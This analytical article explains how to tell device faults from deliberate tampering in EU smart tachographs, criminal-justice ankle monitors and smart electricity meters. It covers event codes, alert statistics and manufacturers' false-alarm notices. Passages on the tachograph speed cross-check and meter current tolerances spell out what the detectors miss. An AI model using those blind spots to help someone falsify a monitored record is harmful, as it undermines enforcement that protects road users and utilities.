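# Telling device malfunction from tampering in tachographs, ankle monitors and smart meters

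## Three monitored devices and why their alarms are ambiguous

A tachograph records how long a truck driver drives and rests, an ankle monitor records where a person under criminal justice supervision goes, and a smart meter records how much electricity a home or business uses. The authority or company that relies on the record is normally somewhere else, while the device is within reach of the person it monitors, who may benefit if the record is inaccurate.

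Manufacturers therefore build in sensors that react to interference. When one triggers, the device sends a tamper alert, whatever the cause. The devices also wear out, lose their radio signal and run out of power. An innocent failure can leave the same trace as a deliberate act, either an alert or a reporting gap (a period when the device should report but doesn't). Somebody then has to decide whether the device failed or a person interfered with it.

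### The truck tachograph

European law requires a tachograph in the trucks and coaches that fall under its rules on driving and rest times. Under *Regulation (EU) No 165/2014* (2014), the equipment has two main parts. The vehicle unit contains a processor, a memory, a clock, a printer, a display and two card slots, one for the driver and one for a co-driver. The motion sensor supplies a signal that represents the vehicle's speed or the distance it has travelled. That signal originates at the gearbox output shaft or the axle, according to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2016/799 Annex IC* (2016). The annex also defines a calibration figure for each vehicle, which is the value of the signal over one kilometre. If the figure in the memory is wrong, the tachograph miscalculates distance and speed even though no component has failed.

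A national authority issues each driver a personal smart card, the driver card, on which the tachograph stores that driver's activity. Inspectors use control cards to read the data, and the haulage company has a card for the data that concern it. At the roadside, a driver must be able to show the driver card and any handwritten records and printouts from that day and the previous 56 days.

Inspectors can also query the newer "smart" tachographs by short-range radio. CORTE, ETF, IRU and SQUARIS's *TRACE 2 Enforcement Guidance Document on Regulation (EU) No 165/2014*, a non-binding text for the European Commission, describes this radio link as a preselection tool. The tachograph sends a limited set of indicators, many of them only true or false, and its event indicators cover the last ten days. An officer who sees a suspicious value still has to stop the truck and check.

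A false record can hide driving beyond the legal time limit. The driver may earn more or get home earlier, and the company may get more deliveries from the same staff. Lawmakers evidently expected employers to pressure drivers, since the European Union regulation forbids companies to give drivers any incentive that could encourage misuse and makes companies liable for their drivers' infringements, though member states may attach conditions to that liability.

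Under the same regulation, the company must have a faulty tachograph repaired as soon as circumstances permit, and en route if the vehicle cannot return to base within a week. Until then, the driver records by hand whatever the tachograph does not record correctly. A genuine breakdown therefore leaves a lawful gap in the electronic record, which gives a driver who wants such a gap a reason to fake a breakdown.

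### The ankle monitor

An ankle monitor allows a court or a probation or parole agency to enforce a curfew, or to keep someone out of an area, without locking them up. The *Criminal Justice Offender Tracking System Standard* (2016), a voluntary standard from the National Institute of Justice, the research arm of the US Department of Justice, describes two designs. In the one-piece design, a single casing on an ankle strap holds the positioning receiver, the mobile transmitter and the battery. In the multi-piece design, the person wears a small tag and keeps a separate tracking unit close by. The institute notes that most models find their position by GPS, although the standard does not require it.

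The data go to a monitoring centre, where staff respond to alerts under the supervising agency's protocol. "Active" systems transmit in near real time. The agency must be able to obtain a position from them within three minutes and must receive alerts within four. Both limits apply only when the satellite and mobile networks are working. "Passive" systems store the data and send them later, so delayed reports are normal.

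A wearer who defeats an ankle monitor can break a curfew or enter a forbidden area undetected, but a malfunction can harm a wearer who has done nothing wrong. The Brookings commentary *Decades later, electronic monitoring of offenders is still prone to failure* warns that a technical glitch can put people on parole or probation back in jail. It also cites a 2011 National Institute of Justice study of 5,000 monitored offenders, many of whom had to take breaks from work and walk around outside until the device regained its signal. In that study, 22 percent said an employer had fired them or asked them to leave because of the monitor.

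The National Institute of Justice standard uses "alert" both for activity by the wearer, such as entering a forbidden zone, and for a change in the device, such as a low battery. Every model that claims to meet the standard must produce an alert when it can no longer determine its position or loses its communications link, but detecting metallic shielding and jamming (using a transmitter to drown out the signal) is optional. A monitoring centre may therefore learn that it has lost contact with a device that meets the standard, but not why.

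### The smart meter

An electricity meter measures energy by adding up power over time. OIML's *Active electrical energy meters* (2012), a model regulation from the International Organization of Legal Metrology, gives the definition as a formula. If u(t) is the voltage at a given instant and i(t) the current, the energy E over a period T is

E = ∫₀ᵀ u(t) · i(t) dt

A smart meter senses current and voltage in separate circuits, and a measuring element multiplies the two signals to produce one proportional to power. If either signal is half its true value, the measured energy is halved too. The total in the register is the same whether the signal is low because a component has degraded or because someone has interfered with the circuit.

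A smart meter adds a clock and a network link. The UK government's draft technical specification for British meters requires both, along with a data store and a switch that can cut off the supply. The supplier reads the meter remotely to bill the customer, and because prices can vary with the time of day, the bill depends on the clock as well as the measured consumption. The customer gains from a false reading by using electricity without being charged for it.

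Under the draft, a meter whose clock differs from the communications hub's by more than ten seconds must not adjust its clock, but must record the difference in its security log and send an alert. The security log would therefore include both ordinary clock drift and attempts to change the time. The meter must also detect attempts at unauthorised physical access. If the supplier has configured it to do so, it then disconnects the supply until an authorised command restores it, so a customer can lose power before anyone has investigated the cause.

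### Four questions behind one alert

People who ask whether a device "was tampered with" are often asking four questions: did the device misreport or go silent, was interference the cause, who interfered, and did that person intend to deceive? Answering one does not always answer the others, and a tamper alert is mainly evidence about the second.

For example, McGrath (2006), in *Utility detects tampering or theft at customer site*, a draft for the utility Southern California Edison, describes customers and contractors who remove a household meter to do electrical work and then put it back. The meter stops measuring and someone has interfered with it, so the answers to the first two questions are yes, but that person may be an electrician the customer hired to rewire a room. McGrath writes that most such cases cause little or no harm. Sometimes, though, the meter is damaged or wrongly seated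 when it goes back in and then records false values, although no one meant to deceive.

Tampering here means deliberately interfering with a device or its signals to falsify or suppress what it reports. The electrician's work doesn't meet that definition, but it does meet the utility's, because McGrath's draft counts every removal, bypass or inversion of a meter as tampering. A utility that counts this way will report more "tampering" than one that requires evidence of intent, even if their customers behave the same way.

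Ankle straps raise a similar difficulty. The National Institute of Justice standard defines circumvention as an action "intended to frustrate or defeat" the proper working of the system, but a strap sensor can detect only that the strap has parted, not the intention behind it. The standard also requires that someone be able to cut through the strap within a minute in an emergency. Paramedics who cut it off an injured wearer would set off the same alert as a wearer who cuts it off to abscond.

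Identifying who interfered is easiest with an ankle monitor, which only one person wears, and harder with a device that several people can reach. A truck may have several drivers, an owner and a workshop that calibrated the tachograph. In McGrath's draft, the person who removes a meter is an "unknown/unauthorized person", who could be the customer, the customer's agent or somebody else. The utility checks whether the removal was authorised only after it receives the removal message, by searching its own records for a permitted job. If it finds none, it may send a representative.

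The European Union's tachograph regulation prohibits any manipulation that could result in false data, and it also prohibits having a device on the vehicle that could be used for that purpose. An inspector who finds such a device therefore does not have to show that a particular journey record is false. The tachograph's own messages are weaker evidence because they leave the cause open. The regulation defines an "event" as an abnormal operation that may result from a fraud attempt, and a "fault" as one that may result from a malfunction.

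How sure the decision-maker has to be depends on the proceedings. In common-law countries, a civil claim, such as a utility's demand for unpaid electricity, succeeds if the court finds it more likely true than not (the "balance of probabilities"). A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, a much higher standard that courts generally decline to express as a percentage.

### How much an alert proves

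Suppose a manufacturer states that its tamper sensor catches 95% of tampering and gives false alerts on only 2% of devices that haven't been tampered with. The chance that an alert means tampering can still be far from 95%, because that figure is the chance of an alert when a device has been tampered with.

Bayes' rule connects them. In words, the probability that someone has tampered with a device that raised an alert equals the share of all devices that have both tampering and an alert, divided by the share of all devices that have an alert for any reason. With T for tampering and A for an alert,

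P(T | A) = P(A | T) × P(T) ÷ [ P(A | T) × P(T) + P(A | not T) × P(not T) ]

P(T) is the base rate, the share of monitored devices that someone has tampered with. P(A | T) is the sensitivity, the share of tampering that the alarm detects. P(A | not T) is the false alarm rate, the share of untampered devices that raise an alert in a given period. The result, P(T | A), is the predictive value of the alert.

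The following figures are illustrative and describe no real product. Of 10,000 device holders, 50 have tampered, a base rate of 0.5%. An alarm with 95% sensitivity flags 47.5 of those 50 on average, and with a 2% false alarm rate it also flags 199 of the other 9,950. The monitoring authority receives 246.5 alerts, of which 47.5 are genuine. The predictive value is therefore 47.5 ÷ 246.5, or about 19%, which means roughly four in five alerts concern holders who have not tampered.

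This result depends heavily on the base rate. With the same alarm, the predictive value would be about 71% at a base rate of 5% and about 2% at 0.05%. An agency therefore cannot use another agency's predictive value unless the two groups of holders tamper about equally often. It also cannot easily measure its own base rate, because it would need to know which alerts came from tampering and how much tampering raised no alert.

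The period also matters. If the 2% is a monthly rate and the months are independent, about 21% of honest holders will raise at least one false alert within a year. A holder's past alerts are weak evidence until someone works out how many an innocent holder would raise over the same period.

The usual remedy is a cross-check, a comparison with a second source that measures the same thing. Suppose the authority in the example cross-checks every flagged device, with a sensitivity of 90% and a false alarm rate of 5%. Suppose also, for now, that the check is independent of the alarm, meaning that it errs no more often on flagged devices than on others. It then confirms 42.75 of the 47.5 genuine alerts and only 9.95 of the 199 false ones, which raises the predictive value to 42.75 ÷ 52.7, or about 81%. But requiring both the alarm and the check to indicate tampering also raises the number of missed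 cases from 2.5 to 7.25 out of 50.

If these numbers were the only evidence, an 81% probability of interference would meet the balance of probabilities standard, but it would not show who was responsible or why. About one confirmed alert in five would still be false, which is hard to reconcile with proof beyond reasonable doubt.

Much of this improvement depends on the checks being independent. Two checks have a common cause when a single failure disturbs both. In a one-piece ankle monitor, for example, the positioning receiver and the mobile transmitter share a battery and a casing. If the battery dies, both stop working, so losing the second signal adds no evidence. A building that blocks satellite signals may also block the mobile network.

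Suppose some of the 199 false alerts come from a fault that always trips the second check too, while that check still has a 5% error rate on all other untampered devices.

| Share of false alerts with a common cause | False alerts that survive the second check | Predictive value after both checks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 81% |
| 10% | 29 | 60% |
| 20% | 48 | 47% |
| 50% | 104 | 29% |
| 100% | 199 | 18% |

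When half of the false alerts have a common cause, the second check raises the predictive value from 19% to only 29%, instead of 81%. When all of them do, the second check leaves the authority slightly worse off than the alarm alone, because it removes some genuine alerts and no false ones. The problem is also hard to spot in ordinary performance figures, because in the first case the second check's false alarm rate across all untampered devices rises only from 5% to about 6%. A tester who examined each check separately could pass both without noticing that they fail together.

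Repeated alerts from the same device also warrant caution because they may share one cause. If a loose contact in a strap sensor triggers ten alerts in a week, those alerts are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten.

The European Union asks, in the preamble to its tachograph law, for vehicle movement data to be corroborated by additional, independent sources inside and outside the tachograph. According to CORTE, ETF, IRU and SQUARIS, smart tachographs therefore use satellite positioning as a second source of motion data. A satellite receiver does not depend on the gearbox, so a worn motion sensor should not affect it. But both sources feed the same vehicle unit and draw on the same vehicle's electrical supply, so they are not independent if the unit or the supply fails.

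## What the devices record about themselves

Investigators looking into a reporting gap or a tamper alert usually start with the device's log of its own condition. The tachograph's log is the easiest to examine, because European law specifies what triggers each entry. Manufacturers and agencies have more freedom to choose the triggers for ankle monitors and meters.

### Events and faults in the tachograph

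Annex IC of the European Union's technical regulation on tachographs lists fifteen kinds of event, which may result from a fraud attempt, and two kinds of fault, which may result from a malfunction. The "card" fault means that a tachograph card failed during operation. The "recording equipment" fault covers failures of the vehicle unit's internals, the printer, the display, data downloading, the sensor, the satellite receiver and the roadside radio link. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/502* (2018), an amendment, added failures of the optional interface with other transport systems and specifies that the tachograph finds faults through self-tests and built-in tests.

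A fault entry shows that a component failed a test, but not why. A sensor that somebody has damaged can fail in the same way as one that has worn out.

Several of the events concern the driver's conduct, such as speeding or driving without an appropriate card, while others can have ordinary explanations. Inserting an expired card is an event. So is a "time overlap", which the tachograph records when a driver card shows a last withdrawal later than the current time. A driver might take the card out of a truck whose clock runs five minutes fast and, two minutes later, put it into a truck whose clock is right. The second tachograph would read a withdrawal time three minutes in the future and record an event, although the driver has done nothing wrong.

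One broken part can also produce either a fault or an event. The tachograph records a fault if the satellite receiver fails its self-test, but an event if the receiver passes the test and delivers no position for three hours of driving. Trouble with the motion sensor can appear as a "sensor fault" or as a "motion data error" event. Which one the tachograph records depends on how it detected the problem, which is a poor guide to the cause.

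According to the preamble to the 2018 amendment, the European Commission wanted the memory to distinguish clock adjustments that follow "a possible tampering attempt or malfunctioning" from adjustments made for other reasons, such as maintenance. The improved record makes that distinction, but it still puts tampering and malfunction in the same class.

### What triggers the main events

The table below gives the triggers that matter most when someone suspects interference. The hexadecimal codes, which identify some of these events in the data, come from Appendix 12 of *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2016/799* (2016). GNSS (global navigation satellite system) is the general term for systems such as GPS and the European Union's Galileo. Some tachographs have their satellite receiver in a separate sealed box outside the vehicle unit, which the regulation calls an external GNSS facility.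 The last column is illustrative and does not come from the regulation.

| Event | Trigger | An innocent cause that would fit |
|---|---|---|
| Power supply interruption | The motion sensor or vehicle unit loses power for more than 200 milliseconds | A loose connector |
| Motion data error | The normal data flow between motion sensor and vehicle unit stops, or the data fail an integrity or authentication check | A damaged cable |
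| Absence of position information (0D) | No satellite position for more than three hours of accumulated driving | A failed antenna |
| Communication error with the external GNSS facility (0E) | No communication for more than 20 continuous minutes while the vehicle is moving | A failed circuit in the box |
| Tamper detection of GNSS (19) | The external box reports a breach of its casing | A defective casing sensor |
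| Time conflict (0B) | The tachograph's clock and satellite time differ by more than one minute | A failing clock |
| Security breach attempt | Any other event that affects the security of the motion sensor, vehicle unit or external GNSS facility | Depends on what triggered it |

All of these entries are less clear than their names suggest. "Security breach attempt", for example, is a catch-all for security problems that have no heading of their own, although it sounds like a finding about somebody's intentions. An investigator needs the detail behind the entry before drawing any conclusion.

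The power supply rule excludes the most common innocent cause, the voltage drop when the engine starts. The annex also requires the manufacturer to define the interruption threshold, so two models in identical trucks may not log the same interruptions. Two hundred milliseconds is short enough for a poor contact on a rough road to produce an entry, and a truck with such a contact could log many.

A breach of the external satellite box can leave either of two records in the vehicle unit. Under Appendix 12, the box must erase its memory, including its cryptographic keys, and either report the breach or stop responding. If it reports the breach, the vehicle unit records "tamper detection". If it stops responding, the vehicle unit records a communication error after 20 minutes of driving, the same error it would record if the box had failed. The appendix gives an expired security certificate its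 own code (1B), so it can be distinguished from a reported breach and a communication error.

The main text of the annex and the appendix differ slightly on when missing satellite positions should be recorded as an event. The annex requires three hours of accumulated driving without position data, whereas the appendix requires three continuous hours without data and a vehicle that is moving when the event is recorded. If a truck loses reception, drives for two hours, stops for a little over an hour and sets off again still without reception, the event is due immediately under the appendix but only after another hour of driving under the annex. An investigator who compares two makes of tachograph may need to ask which wording each manufacturer followed.

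The clock conflict is more informative than most events. According to the 2018 amendment, the tachograph resets its clock from satellite time every 12 hours, or as soon as it next receives a valid time. In a truck with normal reception, a conflict therefore means that the two times diverged by more than a minute in about half a day. Ordinary drift is unlikely to be the cause, since a clock that loses two seconds a day would take a month to lose a minute. The cause must be more abrupt, either a clock failure, interference with the clock or a false satellite time. After 30 days or more without a valid signal, slow drift becomes a plausible explanation again.

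All these thresholds come from the text for version 1 of the smart tachograph, which became compulsory in newly registered vehicles in June 2019. CORTE, ETF, IRU and SQUARIS list a separate technical specification, from 2021, for version 2, which became compulsory in such vehicles on 21 August 2023. The European Commission's consolidated text of the regulation has the same date. An investigator should therefore check a version 2 record against the later text and not assume that the one-minute limit, or any other figure in the table, still applies. The printout or the manufacturer's label shows which version a truck has.

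The version can change during an investigation, because a workshop that replaces a malfunctioning version 1 unit must now install version 2. Trucks in international transport had to switch to version 2 by August 2025, even if their old units still worked.

Version 2 also introduces authentication of the Galileo signal, which lets a receiver check that a navigation message came from Galileo. This would help distinguish a false signal from a poor one. But the operational service was not ready when version 2 became compulsory, and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/980* (2023) provided for a transitional tachograph. CORTE, ETF, IRU and SQUARIS explain that early units work without authentication until a workshop upgrades them. In the meantime, two trucks with the same version number can differ in how well they resist a false signal.

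### What the memory keeps and what it loses

A tachograph stores only some events in full. The 2018 amendment requires it to keep the longest communication error with the external satellite box for each of the last ten days on which one occurred, and the five longest from the past 365 days. Each record contains the start and end times, the cards in the slots at those times, and the number of similar events that day. For clock conflicts, the tachograph keeps the largest discrepancies, with both clock readings.

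Tachographs save memory by recording some interruptions in less detail. If a tachograph loses contact six times in one day, it stores the times of the longest interruption but only counts the other five. If the one that matters was a shorter interruption late in the evening, when the driver should already have stopped, the event record can't show when it began.

Other data can help narrow down the cause of a power interruption. The tachograph must store the vehicle's speed for every second of at least the last 24 hours of movement, and its position after every three hours of accumulated driving. If the speed trace shows the truck driving at motorway speed when the interruption begins and still at speed when it ends, a loose connector is a credible explanation but workshop maintenance is not.

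The card details can help show who interfered. If similar events follow one driver's card from truck to truck, a defective component in any single truck is an unlikely cause. If they occur in one truck regardless of who drives it, a defective component is a more likely explanation, although the owner or a workshop could also have interfered with that truck. Either pattern is stronger evidence than a single entry, but the investigator needs records from enough drivers and vehicles to see it.

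### When the two speeds disagree

The "vehicle motion conflict" event is the result of the tachograph's own cross-check of motion-sensor speed against satellite speed. Appendix 12 sets out the procedure:

1. At least every 10 seconds, the vehicle unit calculates the absolute difference between the two speeds, ignoring which is higher.
2. It collects the differences from the last five minutes of movement. With one reading every 10 seconds, that makes 30.
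3. It discards the highest 20%, which is six readings.
4. It averages the other 24.
5. If that average is above 10 km/h for five uninterrupted minutes of movement, it records a vehicle motion conflict.

If d₁ is the smallest of the 30 differences and d₃₀ the largest, the average in the fourth step is

M = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d₂₄) ÷ 24

Borio, Cano and Baldini (2018), in *Speed Consistency in the Smart Tachograph*, describe this as a trimmed mean. That is more accurate than "median", the term used in Appendix 12, because a median is the middle value of a sorted list. The researchers tested the rule at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service.

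The trimming keeps brief errors from triggering an event. Suppose that 24 of the 30 differences are 3 km/h and the other six are 60 km/h, perhaps because the receiver lost its signal for a minute. A plain average would be (24 × 3 + 6 × 60) ÷ 30 = 14.4 km/h, which is over the limit. The rule discards all six large values, so the trimmed average is 3 km/h and there is no event.

The same calculation shows what we lose by using the rule. The next table keeps the two sizes of difference the same and changes only how many of the 30 readings are large.

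| Readings with a 60 km/h difference | Plain average (km/h) | Trimmed average (km/h) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 10.6 | 3.0 |
| 6 | 14.4 | 3.0 |
| 8 | 18.2 | 7.8 |
| 9 | 20.1 | 10.1 |
| 12 | 25.8 | 17.3 |

A plain average would cross 10 km/h at the fourth large reading, after about 40 seconds. The trimmed average crosses it at the ninth, after about 90 seconds, and then has to stay above it. If the fifth step is read literally, even a large and continuous disagreement takes about six and a half minutes of driving to produce an event. Shorter disagreements leave no motion conflict entry, whether they come from a bad signal or from interference.

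The rule also misses disagreements that last for hours but stay small. If one source always understates the other by the same percentage, the difference grows with speed, so a smaller percentage error is enough to exceed 10 km/h at higher speeds. Borio and colleagues tested this by scaling one set of speeds. An error of about 10% triggered the rule on a motorway, where speeds averaged 110 km/h, but it took about 30% on the roads of their research campus, where speeds averaged about 33 km/h. They conclude that a driver could hide speeding of at most 10 km/h. The rule would also miss a workshop accidentally setting the calibration figure wrong by 5%, which would cause an error of only 4 km/h at 80 km/h.

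The vehicle unit doesn't apply the rule during ferry or train crossings, during calibration, or when it has no satellite position. The last exception is sensible because the unit then has nothing to compare, but it makes the response to a complete loss of signal slower than the response to a wrong signal. The unit records no motion conflict, and it records an "absence of position" event only after three hours. Jamming leaves a long period without a signal, so Borio and colleagues consider it easy to detect. Such a period is easy to notice, but a failed antenna also causes one.

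The experiments used three vehicles, each with a satellite receiver and a reader for the vehicle's own speed data. Two drove repeatedly around the campus at Ispra in Italy, and the third made a return trip on Italian motorways of about 130 km each way. The researchers recorded no false alarms in more than ten hours of data. Individual differences between the satellite and vehicle speeds reached about 10 km/h, mostly because of gaps in the vehicle data or while the car was slowing down. The trimmed average difference stayed below 1 km/h on the campus and was slightly higher on the motorway, but still far below the alarm limit.

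In a 670-metre tunnel, the receiver lost its signal for about 28 seconds. It repeated its last valid speed for 10 seconds and then reported zero, although the car was still moving. The outage affected too few readings to matter. When the researchers lengthened it artificially, the trimmed average stayed reliable for about a minute, and a true median would have stayed reliable for two and a half. A true median would therefore be safer in long tunnels, but it would also take longer to respond to deliberate interference.

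The researchers also shifted one set of speeds in time, to imitate both slow electronics and the replay of an old satellite recording. The trimmed average crossed the limit at a delay of about 6 seconds on the campus and 10 seconds on the motorway, where speeds change less. Slow electronics that delay the speeds by a few seconds would therefore stay within the limit, but a recording from a different journey would normally exceed it. Borio and colleagues infer that an attacker now has to falsify both sources at the same time and make them agree.

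The absence of false alarms in ten hours does not prove much by itself. If false alarms occur at a constant average rate, that result is still compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a rate of up to about 0.3 an hour, or roughly one every three hours and twenty minutes, which no haulier would tolerate. The wide margin between the measured averages and the limit is better evidence, because an innocent error would have to be many times larger than those in the tests to cause an event. The researchers also counted an alarm as soon as the average crossed 10 km/h, without waiting the further five minutes that the official rule requires, so their version should give more false alarms.

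The study used only vehicles lighter than 3.5 tonnes, the weight at which the tachograph rules for goods vehicles applied at the time, and left dense city traffic for later work. Tall buildings disturb satellite reception and stop-and-go driving makes the two speeds diverge, so a truck that has not been tampered with seems most likely to trigger the event in such traffic.

### Reading a truck from the roadside

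Regulation 2016/799 is the legal basis for the radio query that officers use to preselect trucks. It provides, in the European Commission's words, for "remote early detection of possible manipulation or misuse". An officer needs a reader and a control card to decrypt the response. Member states had to equip their enforcement authorities with readers by August 2024.

CORTE, ETF, IRU and SQUARIS list the 19 items that Version 1 sends. These include the registration plate, whether the tachograph has recorded a motion data error or a vehicle motion conflict, whether a valid driver card is present, any sensor fault, the latest clock adjustment, the two most recent calibrations and the start time of the latest security breach attempt. Version 2 adds the time of the last authenticated position and several totals of driving time. The tachograph calculates those totals under common rules, but under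 the guidance they are still an indication that an officer must evaluate.

The message contains too little detail to support a conclusion about cause. A motion conflict appears only as "true" or "false", without the size or duration of the disagreement. Power interruptions appear as a count for the last ten days, so ten flickers from a poor contact look the same as ten long disconnections. A low count doesn't rule out tampering either, since one long interruption could matter more than ten short ones.

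Remote reading is still a good way to decide which trucks to stop. With the illustrative figures from the previous section, officers would find a case in about one in five stops if they stopped only flagged trucks, compared with one in 200 if they stopped trucks at random. That would save officers and honest drivers a lot of time, but a flag alone would be a bad basis for a fine.

The stop therefore has to produce new evidence. The full download shows when the event began and ended and whose card was in the slot, but it comes from the same memory as the radio message. If a defective motion sensor caused the entry, the download will repeat the error in more detail. An officer could independently check one transmitted item, the truck's current recorded speed, against a radar reading. Most other independent evidence, such as the condition of the seals, requires inspecting the vehicle.

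### Alerts from ankle monitors

Unlike a device in a truck, an ankle monitor has to detect whether it is still attached to the right person. The strap sensor provides indirect evidence of this. Typically an electrical conductor or an optical fibre runs through the strap, and the device sends an alert when the circuit or the light path breaks. A case sensor detects when the housing opens. A strap that has cracked with age can trigger the same alert as one that the wearer has cut.

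Other alerts concern the device's ability to report. A low-battery alert warns that the device will soon stop working, and a no-contact alert means that the monitoring centre has received nothing from it for some time. The centre's own computer generates the no-contact alert, since a device that has lost its connection cannot report the loss. In a multi-piece system, another alert shows that the ankle tag is out of range of the tracking unit. The wearer may have left home, or the unit may just be at the other end of the house.

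The order of the messages is often more informative than any single message. If the battery level falls steadily for a day and the device sends a low-battery alert before going silent, the wearer probably did not charge it. That may break the supervision rules, but it isn't evidence of interference with the electronics. A strap alert followed within a minute by silence, from a device with a nearly full battery, is much more suspicious. A device that reconnects and delivers the positions it stored during the gap had lost only its mobile connection, and those positions may show that the wearer spent the evening at home.

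Agencies reduce the number of innocent alerts with a grace period, a time that a condition must last before staff have to act on it. Oklahoma's default is 90 minutes. The effect of such a rule depends on how long innocent interruptions last. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a wearer's device loses contact 20 times a month, for 30 minutes on average, and that the durations follow an exponential distribution, in which short interruptions are common and long ones rare. The share that lasts longer than t minutes is then

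P(duration > t) = e^(−t/30)

With a grace period of 15 minutes, about 12 of the 20 interruptions would reach the staff, compared with only one if the period were 90 minutes. The longer period would also delay the response to a wearer who absconds. Someone driving at 80 km/h could travel 120 km in those 90 minutes before anyone had to respond.

The calculation is too optimistic for some wearers because interruptions have particular causes. A person who works eight-hour shifts in a steel-framed warehouse, for example, may lose contact for the whole of every shift. A 90-minute grace period would help people with brief, scattered interruptions, but this worker would still trigger an alert every working day, and an officer could easily mistake those alerts for a pattern of evasion. Comparing the times of the alerts with the work schedule would reveal the cause.

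Agencies can also set different delays for different alerts. A parted strap usually stays parted, so waiting adds little information, whereas a lost signal often comes back. Using the same delay for both would either slow the response to parted straps or take up staff time on signals that would often have returned without intervention.

### Flags in electricity meters

Meters use simple sensors to detect the most direct kinds of interference. A switch under the cover raises a flag when the cover opens, and a magnetic sensor raises one when the field is unusually strong. A reverse-current flag means energy appears to flow from the customer to the grid. All of these flags can have innocent explanations. The utility's own technicians open covers, a large motor beside the meter produces a magnetic field, and solar panels send electricity to the grid. An installer who reverses the wires can also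 cause an apparent reversal, which the customer may never know about.

The utility can settle some of these cases by checking its own files for a work order on the date of the flag or a registered solar installation, as Southern California Edison proposed to do when a meter reported its removal. Either record explains the flag, but the lack of one is weaker evidence because files are incomplete and customers sometimes install panels without telling anyone.

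A more informative check compares two currents. In an ordinary single-phase supply, current enters the home through the live wire and returns through the neutral wire, so the two should be equal. If they differ, some current is taking another path, and a meter that measured only one wire could miss part of the consumption. With I_L for the live current, I_N for the neutral current and t for the tolerance, the meter raises a flag when

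|I_L − I_N| > t × (the larger of I_L and I_N)

Meters commonly tolerate a difference of 6.25% or 12.5% between the live and neutral currents. If the live wire carries 10 A and the neutral 9.2 A, the difference is 8%, so only a meter with the tighter tolerance raises a flag. Meters need some tolerance because their two current sensors are never identical. If one reads 3% high and the other 3% low, equal currents appear to differ by almost 6%, which is close to the tighter limit.

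Because the tolerance is a percentage, the difference that escapes notice grows with the load.

| Larger current | Smallest difference flagged at 6.25% | Smallest difference flagged at 12.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 A | 0.03 A | 0.06 A |
| 10 A | 0.63 A | 1.25 A |
| 40 A | 2.5 A | 5 A |

At 230 volts, 5 A is 1,150 watts, about as much as a small electric heater uses. Under heavy load, a meter with the looser tolerance would not flag a difference that large. Late at night, when the home draws only 0.5 A, a meter with the tighter tolerance could flag a tiny leakage from an old appliance. Neither tolerance is better in general, because the tighter one detects more diversion but also leads to more technician visits to homes with poor electrical insulation.

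Wiring mistakes cause larger differences. In some older buildings, two flats share a neutral wire, so current that entered through one flat's meter returns through the other's. Both meters can show a mismatch even though nobody has interfered with either. In the flat that carries its neighbour's return current, the neutral current is higher than the live current. A technician who sees opposite mismatches in adjoining flats, starting and stopping together, has good reason to inspect the wiring before accusing anyone.

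Some meters respond to a mismatch by billing on the larger of the two currents. This limits the utility's loss before anyone knows why the currents differ. But a customer whose neutral wire carries a neighbour's current will pay for the neighbour's electricity until an electrician finds the mistake.

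## Laboratory tests and manufacturers' findings of false alarms

When a device's log doesn't show what caused an alert, engineers can sometimes find the cause by reproducing the alert in a laboratory or by identifying the software that generated it. This can show that an innocent cause exists, but not how often it produces alerts, because that depends on how many devices encounter the same conditions in daily use.

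### A truck that accelerates too fast

Under the rules for version 2 of the smart tachograph, the device also records a "motion data error" event if the speed it calculates from the motion sensor rises from 0 to more than 40 km/h within one second and then stays above that speed for at least three seconds. That would take an average acceleration of more than 11.1 m/s², far beyond any truck. A genuine jump therefore means that the signal was missing or wrong while the truck was already moving. Someone may have suppressed the signal, or a damaged cable may have regained contact.

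Some trucks fitted with Stoneridge's SE5000 Smart 2 tachograph recorded the event without any such jump. Stoneridge's *New event !09, DTC 2480, for Abnormal acceleration* (2024), a service letter to workshops dated 24 September, attributes the cases reported until then to an algorithm in software versions 1214 and 1619. The company had identified no alleged tampering among them and promised to revise the software.

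According to the letter, the event is a false positive if it closed when the truck came to a standstill, and the detailed speed record can confirm this if it contains no jump from 0 to over 40 km/h. Stoneridge wrote that neither the driver nor the workshop needs to do anything in such cases. It had sent the letter to CORTE, one of the bodies behind the European enforcement guidance, and was asking the authorities not to impose penalties.

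The standstill test can't distinguish a false jump from a real one, which is what Stoneridge wants it to do. According to the company, the tachograph keeps the event open until the next standstill whenever it detects abnormal acceleration, so an event caused by a real jump would close in the same way. The test may help to separate this trigger from other motion data errors, which share the code 09.

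An officer can read the second-by-second speed record without relying on Stoneridge's opinion. If the speeds climb smoothly, the trigger condition was never met. The record comes from the same motion sensor as the event, so it can't prove that the speeds were accurate. But the event indicates only a jump in the signal, and the record is the right evidence for whether that jump occurred.

The tachograph's detailed speed data may not last long enough, though. The minimum storage is 24 hours of driving, which a driver who drives nine hours a day fills during the third day, whereas roadside checks go back 56 days. A company that wants to defend its driver should therefore download the data as soon as the event appears.

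Stoneridge also said that remote downloads of tachograph data, which many haulage companies make through the vehicle's internal data network, may help to trigger the false events. Stoneridge recommended scheduling downloads for when the truck is stationary and, if the events continue, having a workshop check the wiring. A fleet could test this explanation by checking whether the events cluster around download times and become rarer after the schedule changes.

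### The "hardware sabotage" message

The same model had produced another false alarm earlier that year. On 6 February 2024, the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA), which enforces the tachograph rules in Great Britain, announced that some units were wrongly displaying "hardware sabotage" and recording an event.

Stoneridge (2024) explained the problem two weeks later in a letter from its German subsidiary. The tachograph records the underlying event, code 1C, when it finds that the motion data conflict with the stored data on the driver's activity. The words on the display were unrelated to that event. The event was also unreliable, because the algorithm for it in software 1214 was too sensitive. The algorithm for event 0F was too sensitive as well. The tachograph records that event when its satellite receiver detects an attack or cannot authenticate the navigation messages. By then,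 roadside authorities had penalised some of the company's customers for one or the other of these events.

Stoneridge proposed that authorities disregard any 0F event shorter than 10 minutes and any 1C event shorter than 30 minutes. For longer 1C events, it proposed that they check the truck's average speed for that day and disregard the event if the average was below 80 km/h.

These rules are poor tests of innocence. European trucks have speed limiters set at about 90 km/h, so a truck that also drives through towns and junctions will rarely average 80 km/h, and the speed check would clear almost everybody. The time limits would also excuse a real conflict that lasted 25 minutes. The rules make more sense as a way to prevent unjustified fines until the new software arrived. Stoneridge went further, recommending that authorities penalise either event only if they could prove that a manipulation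 device was present.

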